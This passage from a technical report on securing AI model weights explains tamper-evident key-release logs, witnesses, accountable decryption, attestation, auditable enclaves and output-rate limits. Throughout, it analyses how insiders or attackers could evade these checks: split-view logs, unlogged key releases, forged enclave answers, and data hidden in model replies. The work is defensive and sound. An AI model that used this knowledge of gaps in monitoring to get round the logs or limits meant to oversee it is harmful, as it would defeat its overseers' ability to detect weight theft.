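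For regulators, the weakness of this design is that it assumes the keeper is honest at the start. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assumed that the keeper may be dishonest all along. In their design, the keeper publishes a signed hash of the whole log after each new entry and must be able to prove on demand that a given entry is in the log and that the current log extends an earlier one. With a chain, such a proof requires going through every entry in between, so Crosby and Wallach arranged the hashes in a tree. For a log of 80 million events, they estimated that proving a randomly chosen event was in the log might take 800 megabytes with a chain, compared with 3 kilobytes with their tree. They also stressed that someone has to demand these proofs, because a keeper who knows that nobody will check an entry can falsify it without being caught.

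Certificate Transparency brought these trees into wide use. Certificate issuers record new certificates in public logs, and website owners can check the logs for certificates they never ordered. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) defines the tree and both proofs exactly, and a developer could use its definitions for a log of key releases with little change.

### A tree of eight entries

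This kind of tree is called a Merkle tree. Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so the example below uses two-digit toy hashes. It combines two hashes by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results and keeping the last two digits. For example, 14 and 45 give 42 + 315 = 357, so the combined hash is 57.

The bottom row contains the hashes of eight log entries, in order. Each number above is the combination of the two below it.

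```
                      13
           30                    89
      57        37          41        38
    14  45    07  88      31  64    59  23
```

The number at the top, 13, is called the root. The keeper signs it together with the time and the number of entries. Every entry affects the root. If someone changed the third entry so that its hash became 08, the numbers above it would change from 37 to 40 and from 30 to 51, and the root would change from 13 to 76.

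**Inclusion proof.** Suppose that server 417's key release is the fifth entry, with the hash 31. An auditor has the entry and the signed root, but not the rest of the log. The keeper supplies three hashes: 64, 38 and 30. The auditor then calculates upwards:

- 31 and 64 give 93 + 448 = 541, so 41
- 41 and 38 give 123 + 266 = 389, so 89
- 30 and 89 give 90 + 623 = 713, so 13

The result matches the signed root, so the entry is in the log. The auditor saw only hashes derived from the other seven entries.

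**Consistency proof.** Suppose the auditor had visited earlier, when the log had six entries. The tree then consisted of the left half, with value 30, and one pair, with value 41. Its root was 77, because 30 and 41 give 90 + 287 = 377. The auditor wrote down 77 and now wants to check whether the log with root 13 still contains the same six entries in the same order. The keeper supplies 30, 41 and 38.

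The auditor first combines 30 and 41 and gets 77, the old root. Combining 41 and 38 then gives 89, and combining 30 and 89 gives 13, the new root. Both calculations use the same 30 and 41. Changing any of the first six entries would change one of these hashes, so the keeper can only have added to the log. If the keeper had altered the third entry in the meantime, the left half's hash would be 51 instead of 30, and the auditor would get 40 instead of 77 for the old root.

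With two-digit hashes, a cheat could easily find another set of entries with the same root, but SHA-256 makes that impractical. Laurie and colleagues add one marker to entries and another to combined hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a combined hash as an entry.

An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. The example developer logs 3,000 × 365 = 1,095,000 entries a year. This is slightly more than 2²⁰ (1,048,576), so an inclusion proof needs at most 21 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 672 bytes. A consistency proof can need one more hash, or 704 bytes in total.

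An auditor with access to the complete log does not need such small proofs, because the auditor can rebuild the whole tree. At 500 bytes an entry, a year's log is only about 550 megabytes. Short proofs matter more to parties who should not see the entries, and to small devices that have to check the log thousands of times a day.

### Two versions of the same log

A dishonest keeper can pass all these checks by keeping two logs and showing them to different parties, which is called a split view. Suppose there are 3,000 ordinary requests for the key in one day, and an insider makes ten more. The keeper puts all 3,010 in the log that the broker and its engineers use, but only the 3,000 ordinary requests in the regulator's log. Each log has its own signed roots and only ever grows, so both can supply valid proofs forever. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving log can circumvent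 their auditing this way, and that without further mechanisms users have to treat the log as a trusted third party.

The deception fails as soon as someone compares the two versions. If the regulator and the insurer both hold a root for a log of 500,000 entries and the roots differ, they have contradictory statements signed by the keeper. Crosby and Wallach suggest that everyone who receives a root should pass it on to several auditors, or that the keeper should publish its roots where all auditors can see them. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) puts the roots on a blockchain. This fixes a root publicly, but someone still has to ask for the consistency proofs, and all the parties must know in advance which series of roots to look at, because otherwise the keeper can publish two.

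Witnesses make this comparison routinely. Each witness stores the last root it signed, and countersigns a new one only if the keeper supplies a valid consistency proof from the old root to the new. Relying parties ignore any root without enough countersignatures. A witness that has signed a root from the regulator's version will not sign one from the insider's version, because no valid consistency proof links the two.

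How many signatures are enough depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. Suppose there are five witnesses, and relying parties require *t* signatures. To maintain two versions, the keeper needs 2*t* signatures. An honest witness signs for only one version and a dishonest one may sign for both, so with *f* dishonest witnesses the keeper can collect at most 5 + *f*. The split view is therefore possible only if:

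$$2t \le 5 + f$$

If three of the five witnesses must sign, the keeper needs only one dishonest witness to get two conflicting versions of the log signed. If four must sign, the keeper needs three dishonest witnesses, but the log stalls whenever two witnesses are offline. Requiring four seems the better choice for weights, as long as the witnesses do not all depend on the developer or on one government. A safety institute, an insurer, an auditing firm, a university and a competitor would be hard to corrupt together.

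If the keeper presents a root every ten minutes, each witness receives 144 consistency proofs a day, only about 100 kilobytes in total, and never sees an entry. The keeper can still alter an entry until the first witnesses have signed a root that includes it, so at that interval about 21 entries are exposed at any time. Witnesses should also raise an alarm when no new root arrives, since a keeper could otherwise stop updating the log while requests continue.

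A witness's countersignature shows only that new entries were added to the log without changing or removing earlier ones, so even five honest witnesses will sign a log full of false entries if those entries haven't been changed.

### Events that never enter the log

Hashes and witnesses reveal altered entries but not events that were never logged, because those events never had a hash that could go missing. Numbering the entries does not reveal them either, because a deleted entry leaves a gap in the numbers but an event that was never logged does not.

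Even if nobody can alter a log, people can bypass it or enter false events. An insider with emergency access to the encryption keys can use them without contacting the broker. A developer can run a second broker with the same key and no log. An intruder who controls the broker can make it release a key without logging the release. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which proposes checking a model's recorded replies for hidden weight data, assumes that the records are complete and accurate. The check fails if an attacker can send one reply and log another that the model would plausibly have given, even if nobody has tampered with the server.

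One defence is a second record that anyone able to alter the access log does not control. At DigiNotar, the estimate of victims came from a service that browsers use to check whether a certificate is still valid. That service had received requests about the false Google certificate from 298,140 internet addresses. For model weights, the servers' restart records can be the second record if someone other than the suspect keeps them.

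Certificate Transparency deals with omissions from the log more directly, by making unlogged certificates useless. The log gives the issuer a signed receipt for each certificate, and Laurie and colleagues intended browsers eventually to refuse certificates without one. An intruder at an issuer can still create a false certificate secretly, but has to publish it in the log before such a browser will accept it.

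Any suitable computer can run stolen weights once they are readable, with no browser to check them first. The developer therefore has to make logging a condition of decrypting the weights.

### Accountable decryption

*Making Decryption Accountable* (Ryan, 2017) describes a protocol for keeping such a log. Anyone who has both a decryption key and an encrypted file can decrypt the file without leaving a log entry. Ryan therefore puts the key in a trusted hardware device that never reveals it. The device decrypts a file only after checking a proof that the request is in the log. It needs to store only the most recent root hash it has received, which is 32 bytes long, rather than the whole log.

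The key broker could work in the same way. The device would hold the broker's key, which decrypts the data key for the weights. When server 417 starts, the exchange would be as follows:

1. Server 417 sends its request, its encrypted data key and its attestation reports.
2. The log's keeper asks the device for the last root it has seen, *H*.
3. The keeper enters the request in the log, which gives the log a new root, *H*′.
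4. The keeper sends the device the request, the new root, an inclusion proof that the request is in the log with root *H*′, and a consistency proof that this log extends the one with root *H*.
5. The device checks both proofs and the attestation.
6. If everything is valid, the device decrypts the data key, encrypts it again for server 417 and replaces *H* with *H*′.

Ryan's protocol includes the log and the two proofs, while the attestation check is part of the broker's usual procedure. At 3,000 requests a day, the device receives less than 1,400 bytes of proofs per request and checks them with a few dozen hash calculations. The device does not have to trust the keeper, because a keeper who leaves out the request cannot produce the inclusion proof.

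The keeper could still show the device a log that includes a thief's request, which the device might then grant, while showing the regulator a log without it. Ryan notes that the device cannot reliably take part in the exchange of roots among users, so he has it also accept a value that nobody could have predicted and sign that value together with its current root. The value might combine random numbers from several users, or the date and the day's closing figure of a stock exchange. A regulator that contributed a random number this morning knows that the signed root is from today, and can demand a consistency proof between that root and its own copy of the log.

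Another solution is for the device's program to require countersignatures on *H*′ from four witnesses before it decrypts anything. A secret version of the log is then useless to a thief. However, servers cannot start while too many witnesses are offline, so a developer might prefer Ryan's daily check for ordinary starts and require countersignatures for rare operations, such as decrypting a backup.

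Ryan also points out that if users cannot reach the log or the device, decryptions could take place without their knowledge. They would at least know that someone had shut them out, and he advises them to assume that the agreement has broken down. A regulator could make this a formal rule by counting any day without a fresh signed root as a day without evidence.

### What accountable decryption takes for granted

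The guarantee holds only if nobody can obtain the key from anywhere but the device. The device should therefore generate the key itself, either in front of witnesses or with an attestation of the program that generates it. A developer that generates the key on an ordinary computer and then loads it into the device could keep a copy.

The unencrypted weights raise the same difficulty, because the developer had them in readable form during training. Accountable decryption can show an honest developer what its staff and cloud operator did with the encrypted files. For a regulator who suspects the developer, it covers only copies that the developer made under supervision or that training machines encrypted before anyone could read them.

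The device must also keep its last root through a power failure. Someone who could reset it to last week's root could start a new branch of the log there, obtain keys on that branch and later reset the device again. Some TEEs have no lasting storage of their own, so they need other hardware whose state cannot be set back, such as a counter that only increases. *Right to History* (2026) mentions an earlier design, attested append-only memory, which places a record that can only be added to inside the trusted part of a machine.

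The log also depends on the security of the hardware. Ryan suggests that an international coalition of companies with reputations to protect could manufacture the device jointly. Prototypes have used existing hardware. Severinsen's thesis describes one that uses Intel's SGX, from which researchers extracted attestation keys in 2025. An attacker who can also extract the decryption key can decrypt the weights without creating a log entry.

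*Accountable Decryption made Formal and Practical*, by Li, Li, Ryan and colleagues, aims to limit the damage from such a failure. The protocol should ensure that someone who decrypts illegitimately cannot escape detection and punishment, and that nobody can frame an honest person. If an attacker has taken over the trusted device, the attacker should still be unable to read the data, and the users should have some chance of noticing.

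Their system, Portex, meets the secrecy requirement by giving the TEE only part of each decryption key. The person who decrypts the data supplies the rest. Inspectors pose as ordinary users to give users a chance of noticing misconduct. An inspector requests a key, then checks whether the request appears in the log and whether the key works. Misconduct is hardest to detect when a device secretly creates a key and logs nothing. Each proper key depends on a random number that the requester chose, so a key that does not match is evidence of misconduct, but an inspector has to come across it first. Li and colleagues accept that this detection is probabilistic. Portex took about 5.5 milliseconds per decryption with 300,000 entries in the log, equivalent to 100 days in the example.

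Inspectors could easily test a log of key releases. An auditor could start a server with a decoy model at an unannounced time and check that the correct entry appeared within ten minutes. Many successful tests would show that the broker normally logs what it should. They would provide less evidence about whether the broker recognises inspectors' requests and logs those while omitting a thief's.

A developer could also divide the key among several organisations so that no single device can leak it, but this does not automatically create a record of decryption. According to an abstract published by IACR (2024), an association of cryptographers, the holders of a divided key can combine their parts through a joint computation and decrypt data without being detected. The abstract describes a proposed form of encryption in which decrypting always produces a proof that the parties did it. This method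 is still being researched, so a developer that divides its key today must rely on at least some holders refusing to collude.

Software can check part of this design before anyone builds it. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols* (Cheval, Moreira and Ryan) extends ProVerif, a program that searches security protocols for flaws, to handle designs with Merkle trees. Such a check can find an error in the order or content of the messages, but not a bug in the broker's code or a weakness in its chip.

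Finally, somebody has to read the log and recognise a request that should not be there. *DECIM*, by Yu, Ryan and Cremers, applies the same idea to messaging. Every use of a phone's key must be recorded in a log, and the phone's owner checks it for uses they did not make. The owner can do this because they know roughly when they used the phone, but nobody remembers 3,000 automatic requests by 1,000 servers. The developer therefore needs a program that compares each request with the inventory, the restart records and the approvals. An independent party should be able to run the same program.

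### What happens after the key is released

Even with accountable decryption, one entry covers everything server 417 does with the weights until it restarts. An attacker who takes over the running inference program makes no new request, so neither the log nor the server's measurements change.

Logging each later use of the weights would not solve this. A running model reads most or all of its weights for every word or part of a word it produces, so the weights are in constant use on every server. A thief copying them would add one more read to an enormous number of legitimate ones, and the attacker controls the software that would have to report it. A log of key releases therefore limits which machines could have leaked the weights and when, but it does not show whether any of them did.

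The developer can narrow the gap with other logs. File storage can record who reads the encrypted weight files. The developer can also require administrators to connect through a gateway that records their sessions, so that they cannot switch off the recording from the machine they are working on.

| Log | Entries a day in the example | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
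| Key releases | 3,000 | Which machines became able to read the weights | Copying after the release |
| File reads | About 47 million | Someone collecting encrypted files or a forgotten readable copy | Stolen disks and duplicates that a cloud operator makes |
| Administrator sessions | Perhaps a few dozen | Commands that a person typed | Programs that keep running after the session, and access that bypasses the gateway |

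The figure for file reads assumes that each server loads 1 TB in 64-megabyte pieces, or 15,625 reads per start. The figure works out to about 540 reads a second, more than twice the rate at which Beshane's prototype could write log entries to disk one by one. The storage system would have to save entries in batches, in which case a crash could lose the last few, or record one entry per file instead of per piece. Accountable decryption is practical for key releases partly because there are so few of them.

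Session records are much smaller but harder to interpret. An administrator can type a harmless-looking command that starts a harmful program, and a reviewer may not notice. The draft SL5 standard avoids much of this review work by banning interactive sessions on machines that hold weights, so any recorded session is a violation. AI agents now do some administrative work too. *Right to History* proposes recording their actions at the operating-system level in a Certificate Transparency-style log.

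The logs are more useful when compared. In the example, each start should produce one key release and one complete reading of the weight files. If someone reads all the files without requesting a key, they may be making a backup or collecting an encrypted copy to decrypt later. If the servers always load their weights from central storage, a key release without any file reads is more worrying, because the requester may already have the encrypted files.

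## Letting outsiders check code and logs without taking copies

If server 417's measurement matches the reference value, that shows which program the server loaded but not what the program does. An approved program with a hidden flaw would therefore pass every time.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for users to verify that an AI agent's replies passed through a guardrail, a program that screens requests and replies for harmful or false content. Jin and colleagues ran the guardrail in a TEE, which signed each reply together with the guardrail's measurement. They then altered the guardrail's code ten times, and the attestation and the reply 100 times each, and the verification caught every change. But one of the guardrails, Llama Guard 3, recognised only 54% of the unsafe content in their tests, so a user could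 receive a valid attestation for a reply whose unsafe content the guardrail had missed. A dishonest developer could also study the published guardrail and find ways around it. Jin and colleagues warn that nobody should advertise such a proof as proof of safety.

The same caution applies to a program that handles weights. Someone has to read it, but the developer has reasons not to make it public.

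### Publishing the source code

The most open solution is to publish the source code. Anyone can then read it, compile it and compare the resulting hash with the one in the attestation report. This requires a reproducible build, meaning that the same source always compiles to the same bytes. Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible because the compiler inserts the date or a folder name, and a single different byte changes the whole hash.

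*They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 programs for TEEs. Only 27 came with both source code and a reference value. The researchers could reproduce the hashes of ten of these, and for three of the ten they needed information the developers had not published. One Microsoft program matched only when they compiled it in a folder with the same name as Microsoft's. A version of the MongoDB database could never match, because every build generated a new certificate and included it in the measured program. Ten of the twelve developers they interviewed said reproducibility was not a priority or that they had not considered it.

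Most of the 115 were open-source projects for Intel's SGX, and about a quarter were academic, so the figures are weak evidence about frontier AI companies. They do suggest that reproducible builds take deliberate effort. The technical obstacles seem manageable, since the programs that Wilde and colleagues reproduced without help include one from the messaging service Signal.

If a build cannot be made reproducible, the developer can compile the program inside a TEE, which signs the hash of the source together with the hash of the result. *Kettle* (2026) explains that outsiders then no longer have to repeat the build, but they have to trust the TEE's hardware. They also need a reliable hash of the build environment, which could come from a reproducible build of that much smaller program.

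Publishing the source shows competitors any clever methods it contains and lets attackers search it for flaws. If the developer publishes a security fix and takes ten days to install it on all its servers, attackers can work out the flaw from the fix and exploit that flaw on servers that haven't been updated. Publication suits the small loading program that Pattern Labs and Anthropic proposed, but a developer is unlikely to publish the much larger code that makes its model run fast.

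### Apple's public log of approved software

Apple publishes its programs mainly in compiled form. Its Private Cloud Compute (PCC) runs AI features that are too demanding for a phone. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Apple promised that users' devices would send data only to servers that attest to running publicly listed software. The list is an append-only log. Apple therefore cannot secretly prepare a special version for one user's data, because the user's phone would reject any version not in the log.

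A key broker could likewise release keys only to programs listed in a public log. The developer could still approve a bad program, but could not approve it briefly and then erase the record. This works even if the log contains only hashes, which reveal nothing to competitors except how often the developer releases software. But from hashes alone, outsiders can tell only that everyone sees the same list, not what the listed programs do.

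Apple goes further by publishing the programs themselves. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers check the log's consistency, download each release and start it in a virtual machine on a Mac. According to *OpenPcc* (2026), which compares several such services, researchers can inspect what runs but cannot rebuild it, because Apple has published only part of the source code and build process. They have to analyse much of the system in compiled form, which is slower than reading source code. Attackers and competitors face the same difficulty, which gives Apple's secrets some protection, though a determined competitor can learn a lot from a compiled program.

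The timing of publication is a bigger problem for weights. In its 2024 announcement, reproduced by ComputerBase, Apple promised to publish each release within 90 days of its entry in the log, or once relevant updates are available if that is sooner. A release could therefore run for weeks before outsiders see it. The delay helps keep unfixed flaws from attackers, and the prospect of later exposure may deter Apple from misusing its own software. But a malicious inference program on server 417 could send out the whole model in 80 seconds, so when weights are at stake, someone should examine a new release before it receives a key.

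Inspection can also miss flaws. Drinor Selmanaj, the founder of the security company Sentry, received $150,000 for finding one in PCC. *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that he exploited a faulty check during a server's startup, wrote files with the system's highest privileges and diverted data connected with AI requests to his own machine.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* is still a useful model for reviewers. It forbids any interface through which staff could bypass the protections, even during a serious outage, and any way for staff to widen their access by loading more software at runtime. A reviewer could check server 417's program for violations of both rules.

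*OpenPcc* objects that Apple both runs the service and vouches for the hardware. Apple partly addressed this in 2026 when it extended PCC to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that attestation there depends on at least two independent manufacturers for components that could leak user data, and that Apple keeps an append-only record of all the Google hardware in the system. Apple also still pays for a conventional audit, in which Ernst & Young examined, for the year to April 2026, Apple's controls over the system that sets up PCC servers, according to Apple's SOC 3 report (2026).

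### An auditor who signs the hash

A developer that wants to keep its code secret can show it to one auditor. The auditor reads the source on the developer's premises, compiles it there and signs a hash of the result. The broker accepts only hashes the auditor has signed. This doesn't reveal the code to competitors directly, but it makes the auditor's staff a target for bribery.

Frequent updates make careful review difficult. If the developer releases a new version every week and each review takes five working days, the reviews take 260 working days a year, which is a full-time job for one person, and delay every release by a week. The auditor could read only the changes, but several changes that look harmless can together create a leak. For an urgent fix, the developer could use an exception that expires after seven days and have the auditor review the code in that time.

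The relying party also has to trust the auditor's diligence. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) points out that a certifier's signature does not prove that any inspection took place. It proposes running automated checks inside a TEE instead, such as searches of source code for known kinds of mistakes. The TEE signs a certificate containing the hash of the source, the settings of the check and its result. A second TEE compiles the same source and signs a certificate linking the source's hash to the compiled program's measurement. The verifier confirms that both certificates contain the same source hash and that the measurement matches the one the running server reports. The programs in the two TEEs have to be public, but the developer's source code stays secret.

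Imamura's prototype runs only one security scanner on Python code in an SGX enclave and produces the certificate for that check. A program can pass every automated check and still contain a well-hidden leak. Imamura acknowledges that the developer may also run many checks and show only the favourable results. The relying party should therefore specify in advance which checks it requires and with what settings.

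Automated checks can keep up with weekly releases much better than a human reader can. However, if a manufacturer withdraws its approval of a TEE's firmware, the old certificates fail and the developer has to repeat the checks and the build. If the build is not reproducible, the new program will have a different measurement, so the developer also has to reinstall it on every server. It is probably best to automate the routine checks and have an auditor read the small part of the code that controls keys and network connections.

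### Running a test on both sides' secrets

An auditor may want to examine more than code. The developer will not hand over its weights or its full access log, and the auditor may not want to reveal its test questions, since the developer could prepare the model for them. Both can put their secrets into an auditable enclave, a TEE that runs a program both have approved and releases only an answer in a form they agreed on beforehand.

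Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a version for testing AI models:

1. A TEE starts from a public base program, generates a key pair and signs a report containing its measurement and public key.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the report. The developer encrypts the model for the TEE, and the auditor encrypts the test program and the test questions.
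3. The TEE decrypts both and runs the test in a sandbox, a walled-off area from which the test and the model cannot interfere with the base program.
4. The test produces one overall result, such as the percentage of correct answers.
5. The TEE signs the hashes of the model and the test together with the result, publishes them in a log and shuts down.

A second TEE can later serve the model to customers. It checks that the model's hash matches the published audit, so customers can verify that they are using the model that passed.

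Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with 8 billion weights, in one of Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They compressed it to 4 bits per weight to fit in memory and ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. It answered 51.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for a less compressed version on a GPU. The two versions gave similar shares of toxic replies, at 2.4% and 2.6%.

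The costs were high because the enclave had no GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a comparable ordinary processor and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave therefore cost nearly 50 times as much as the GPU. The 21.7 times given in the paper's summary compares the ordinary processor with the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times in a version with a GPU that supports confidential computing.

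A later test suggests that outsiders can now check large models this way. In June 2026 Tinfoil, which sells confidential computing services, published McCann-Sayles and Verma's *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. It proposes a "verifiable clean room", in which the auditor brings a test, the developer brings the weights, and both receive proof of which program ran. The think tank Pour Demain used Tinfoil's platform to examine GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. Its tools recorded the model's internal calculations and its replies.

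Confidential mode slowed this work by 33–38%, compared with 5–7% for ordinary use. Most of the extra delay arose because the tools send instructions to the GPU one at a time, and each must cross an encrypted link. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect better software to remove part of this delay. Tinfoil has an interest in a favourable result. The test shows that such an audit is feasible, but it does not show that a leading developer would accept one. Recordings of a model's internal calculations could reveal a good deal about its weights, so Pour Demain's design restricts and monitors what the auditor can take out.

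### Three questions for a private log

An access log is much easier to process than a model. An ordinary processor with a TEE can read a full year of the example developer's log, so the auditor does not have to rely on a sample.

In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the auditor and a regulator agree on the test, and the developer never sees it. This secrecy makes sense when a developer could train its model to pass. For a log, the developer should also read the auditor's program, because a hidden program could leak secrets in its output. Seeing the program gives the developer less of an advantage with a log, because witnesses have already countersigned the log's root hash and the developer can no longer change the entries.

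The developer supplies the log, the random numbers that open its hidden fields, the stored attestation reports and the dated list of approved software. The auditor supplies the countersigned root, a register of approved chips and the servers' restart records, preferably from someone other than the developer. The program first recalculates the root from the log. If the result differs from the countersigned root, the developer has submitted a different log, and the program stops without outputting any answers. Otherwise it outputs answers to three questions.

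| Question | Example of a breach that would produce a "yes" |
| --- | --- |
| Did any key go to a machine that was not on the register at the time? | A thief starts the approved program on a stolen server |
| Did any key go to a machine whose software was neither approved nor covered by a valid exception? | An insider installs firmware with a known flaw |
| Did any server's key releases differ in number from its restarts on any day? | Someone requests a key without a normal start |

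Answering the second question takes the most computation. The log contains only a hash of each start's nine attestation reports, so the program has to check the signatures on the stored reports themselves, almost ten million a year. That might take a few hours, which is acceptable for a check that runs monthly or yearly.

If all three answers are "no", the auditor learns that the log contains none of these violations, but not who approved an exception or which chips the developer uses. If an answer is "yes", the program could also give the number of the first suspicious entry. The developer would then reveal the hidden fields of only that entry and explain it.

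The auditor should also be able to enter secret data of its own into the program. For example, if inspectors have started servers with decoy models at unannounced times, the auditor can enter the list of those starts. The program then checks that each one appears in the log, without revealing to the developer which starts were tests.

A developer that has extracted a TEE's signing key could forge three "no" answers, so Imamura recommends that a third party with no reason to cheat host such checks. The parties could also run the program on TEEs from two manufacturers and require the answers to agree. But the private log would then be in two places, and Schnabl and colleagues note that one broken TEE is enough to leak the inputs.

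### Questions that leak and questions that miss

Even an enclave that works perfectly can leak secrets through its answers. Suppose the auditor may ask how many exceptions staff approved last year, and how many they approved not counting one particular engineer. If the answers are 12 and 9, the engineer approved three, which neither answer reveals alone. An attacker who saw both answers could use them to decide whom to bribe.

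Yes-or-no answers also leak information if the auditor can keep asking questions. With *k* answers, an auditor can distinguish up to 2ᵏ possibilities. For example, ten questions such as "Are there more than 512 servers?" can find the exact size of a fleet of 1 to 1,024 servers, because each answer halves the range. The three fixed questions have only eight possible combinations of answers, so one run reveals at most three bits.

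The program's other output needs the same attention. A 32-byte "reference number" attached to the result can hold an entire decryption key, and an error message or the program's running time can also carry information. The developer should keep all keys out of the inputs and require a fixed format, a fixed delivery time and a limit on the number of runs. It should also forbid the auditor from running the same questions separately on each day's entries, since 365 sets of answers reveal far more than one.

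A cautious developer might therefore prefer vague questions, which can miss the theft. For example, "Did at least 99.9% of keys go to registered machines?" would allow 1,095 improper releases a year, so the answer would still be "yes" if a thief obtained ten keys.

Totals have a similar weakness. If a thief makes ten extra requests and ten genuine starts are missing from the log, the number of releases still equals the number of restarts, so asking about the yearly total would reveal neither problem. Comparing the numbers for each server and each day makes such a coincidence much less likely.

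The auditor should supply a reference list that the developer cannot edit alone. If the program checks each release against the developer's own list for that day, it will accept a machine that an insider added for one night.

Before using the program on the real log, the developer and the auditor should each write fake logs with planted violations, such as an expired exception or a machine that was listed for a single night. If the program returns "no" for every question about one of these logs, they should revise the questions. The test takes little effort, and both sides can repeat it whenever they hear of a new kind of attack.

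### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The developer could use one to prove that the log with a given root contains no release to a machine outside a given register. The auditor would check the proof against the countersigned root and the register. The log would never leave the developer's computers. This method doesn't use a TEE, so a stolen signing key would not help a dishonest developer.

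The disadvantage is the computation needed to produce the proof. Imamura notes that this grows with the complexity of the calculation and considers the method impractical for compiling software or running elaborate code checks. Some efficient versions also need several parties to carry out a trusted setup first. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) also judges that such proofs take too much computation for models with tens of billions of weights.

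The question about registered machines is much simpler, because it mostly requires hashing and comparing. A day's 3,000 entries need roughly 50,000 basic steps of SHA-256, which an ordinary processor completes in well under a second. In a common type of zero-knowledge proof, each step becomes tens of thousands of equations, so the proof for one day would involve about a billion equations. That is a lot of computation, but a company that trains frontier models could probably do it, and hash functions designed for such proofs would greatly reduce the work. Verifying millions of attestation signatures this way would be much harder.

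A zero-knowledge proof is also less flexible than an enclave, because the party that produces the proof normally has to know all the secret data. To prove that its log contains the inspectors' unannounced tests, the developer would have to learn which starts were tests. An enclave can combine secrets from both sides.

Neither method reveals unlogged releases or copying after a proper release, and either can miss a theft if the statement to be proved or the question put to the enclave is badly chosen. For now, the enclave seems the better tool for the full set of questions. A proof about registered machines would be a valuable second check where the relying party does not trust the hardware. Where both sides accept the same auditor, the simplest solution is to let that auditor read the whole log in a guarded room and leave without a copy.

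## Limiting and measuring the data that leaves

Attestation and the access log may not reveal an attacker who takes over the inference program after the key release, but that attacker still has to get a very large file out of the building. The developer can limit how much data leaves and check what it contains.

A developer can block almost every outgoing connection from a server that holds weights, except the replies to customers. In the example, the developer's servers send 1,000 GB of replies a day, or about 170 billion words. That volume is realistic for a large service, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2024 that ChatGPT produced about 100 billion words a day.

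Limiting the volume of outgoing data can help protect model weights because they are large, though it would not protect a password, which fits into a single message. A reviewer of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 LessWrong post, argues that a limit can slow a theft over the network so much that the thief would have to resort to a physical attack.

The time a theft takes also depends on how many servers the thief controls. One server that sends its usual 1 GB a day would need 1,000 days to send the 1 TB model. A thief who controls all 1,000 servers can have each send a different thousandth of the file and finish in one day.

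### A limit built into the hardware

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclaves that hold weights. The limit has to be in hardware because an intruder with an administrator's password could raise a limit set in software.

The example developer's replies average 93 megabits per second, so a 100-megabit link could carry them at their average rate. That link can carry at most 1,080 GB a day, so sending the whole model through it would take 22 hours, compared with 80 seconds through server 417's 100-gigabit connection. If someone is watching, the delay gives the developer time to notice the theft and disconnect the servers. A real service would need a faster link for its busiest hours, which would shorten the delay.

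The developer would set a limit that protects the weights without anyone monitoring the traffic by dividing the size of the smallest file worth stealing by the minimum time a theft should take. If that file is the 250 GB compressed version and the theft should take at least a year, no more than 0.68 GB a day may leave. The example service sends almost 1,500 times as much. A laboratory that uses its models internally could probably work within such a limit, but a public service could not.

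The draft gives no number for the bandwidth thresholds, which its chapter *Open questions* lists as unsettled and dependent on the size of the model and the expected attacker. The chapter *Security architecture* warns that having to carry larger transfers on encrypted disks significantly affects training a model across several sites.

To check whether a limit is in force, an outside inspector can first trace every connection out of the enclave, confirm that each passes through a limiting device, and seal the devices. The inspector can then send a large decoy file from inside and time its arrival outside. The test should run for at least a day, because a device may allow short bursts above its average rate.

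Between visits, the evidence has to come from meters. The relying party could own a second meter on the outer side of the device, and both meters could record their daily totals in the witnessed log. Government networks offer a precedent with data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. GCSB's *Diodes*, a chapter of the New Zealand government's information security manual, recommends independently evaluated diodes for certain connections. It also recommends monitoring the volume of data that crosses them, because a sudden change can indicate malicious activity.

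The developer can also compare the meter readings with its customers' bills. If customers paid for 250 billion tokens, at four bytes a token, their replies should total 1,000 GB. If the meter shows 1,250 GB, then 250 GB of other data has also left. But a thief who hides data inside the replies that customers paid for does not change the total, so catching that thief requires checking the replies themselves.

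### Replaying replies with the same seed

A language model's choice of words looks random, but a computer makes it by a fixed procedure. For each token, the model calculates a score for every candidate. The server then adds a random offset to each score and sends the candidate with the highest total:

$$t^{*} = \arg\max_i \left( \frac{l_i}{T} + g_i \right)$$

Here *l* is the model's score for candidate *i*, *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the replies are, and *g* is the random offset. The server calculates all the offsets from one starting number, the seed. Suppose "large" has a score of 2.0 and "big" has 1.9, their offsets are 0.3 and 0.6, and *T* is 1. The totals are 2.3 and 2.5, so the server must send "big". If it sends "large", anyone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can tell that something is wrong.

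*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, a November 2025 paper by Roy Rinberg and colleagues, turns this into a check. A gateway between the inference servers and the internet records each prompt and reply, along with the seed and the exact versions of the model and code. A separate, trusted server then recalculates a random sample of the replies. It can feed each finished reply through the model in a single pass and get the scores for every position at once. This typically processes tokens three to ten times as fast as generating them one by one.

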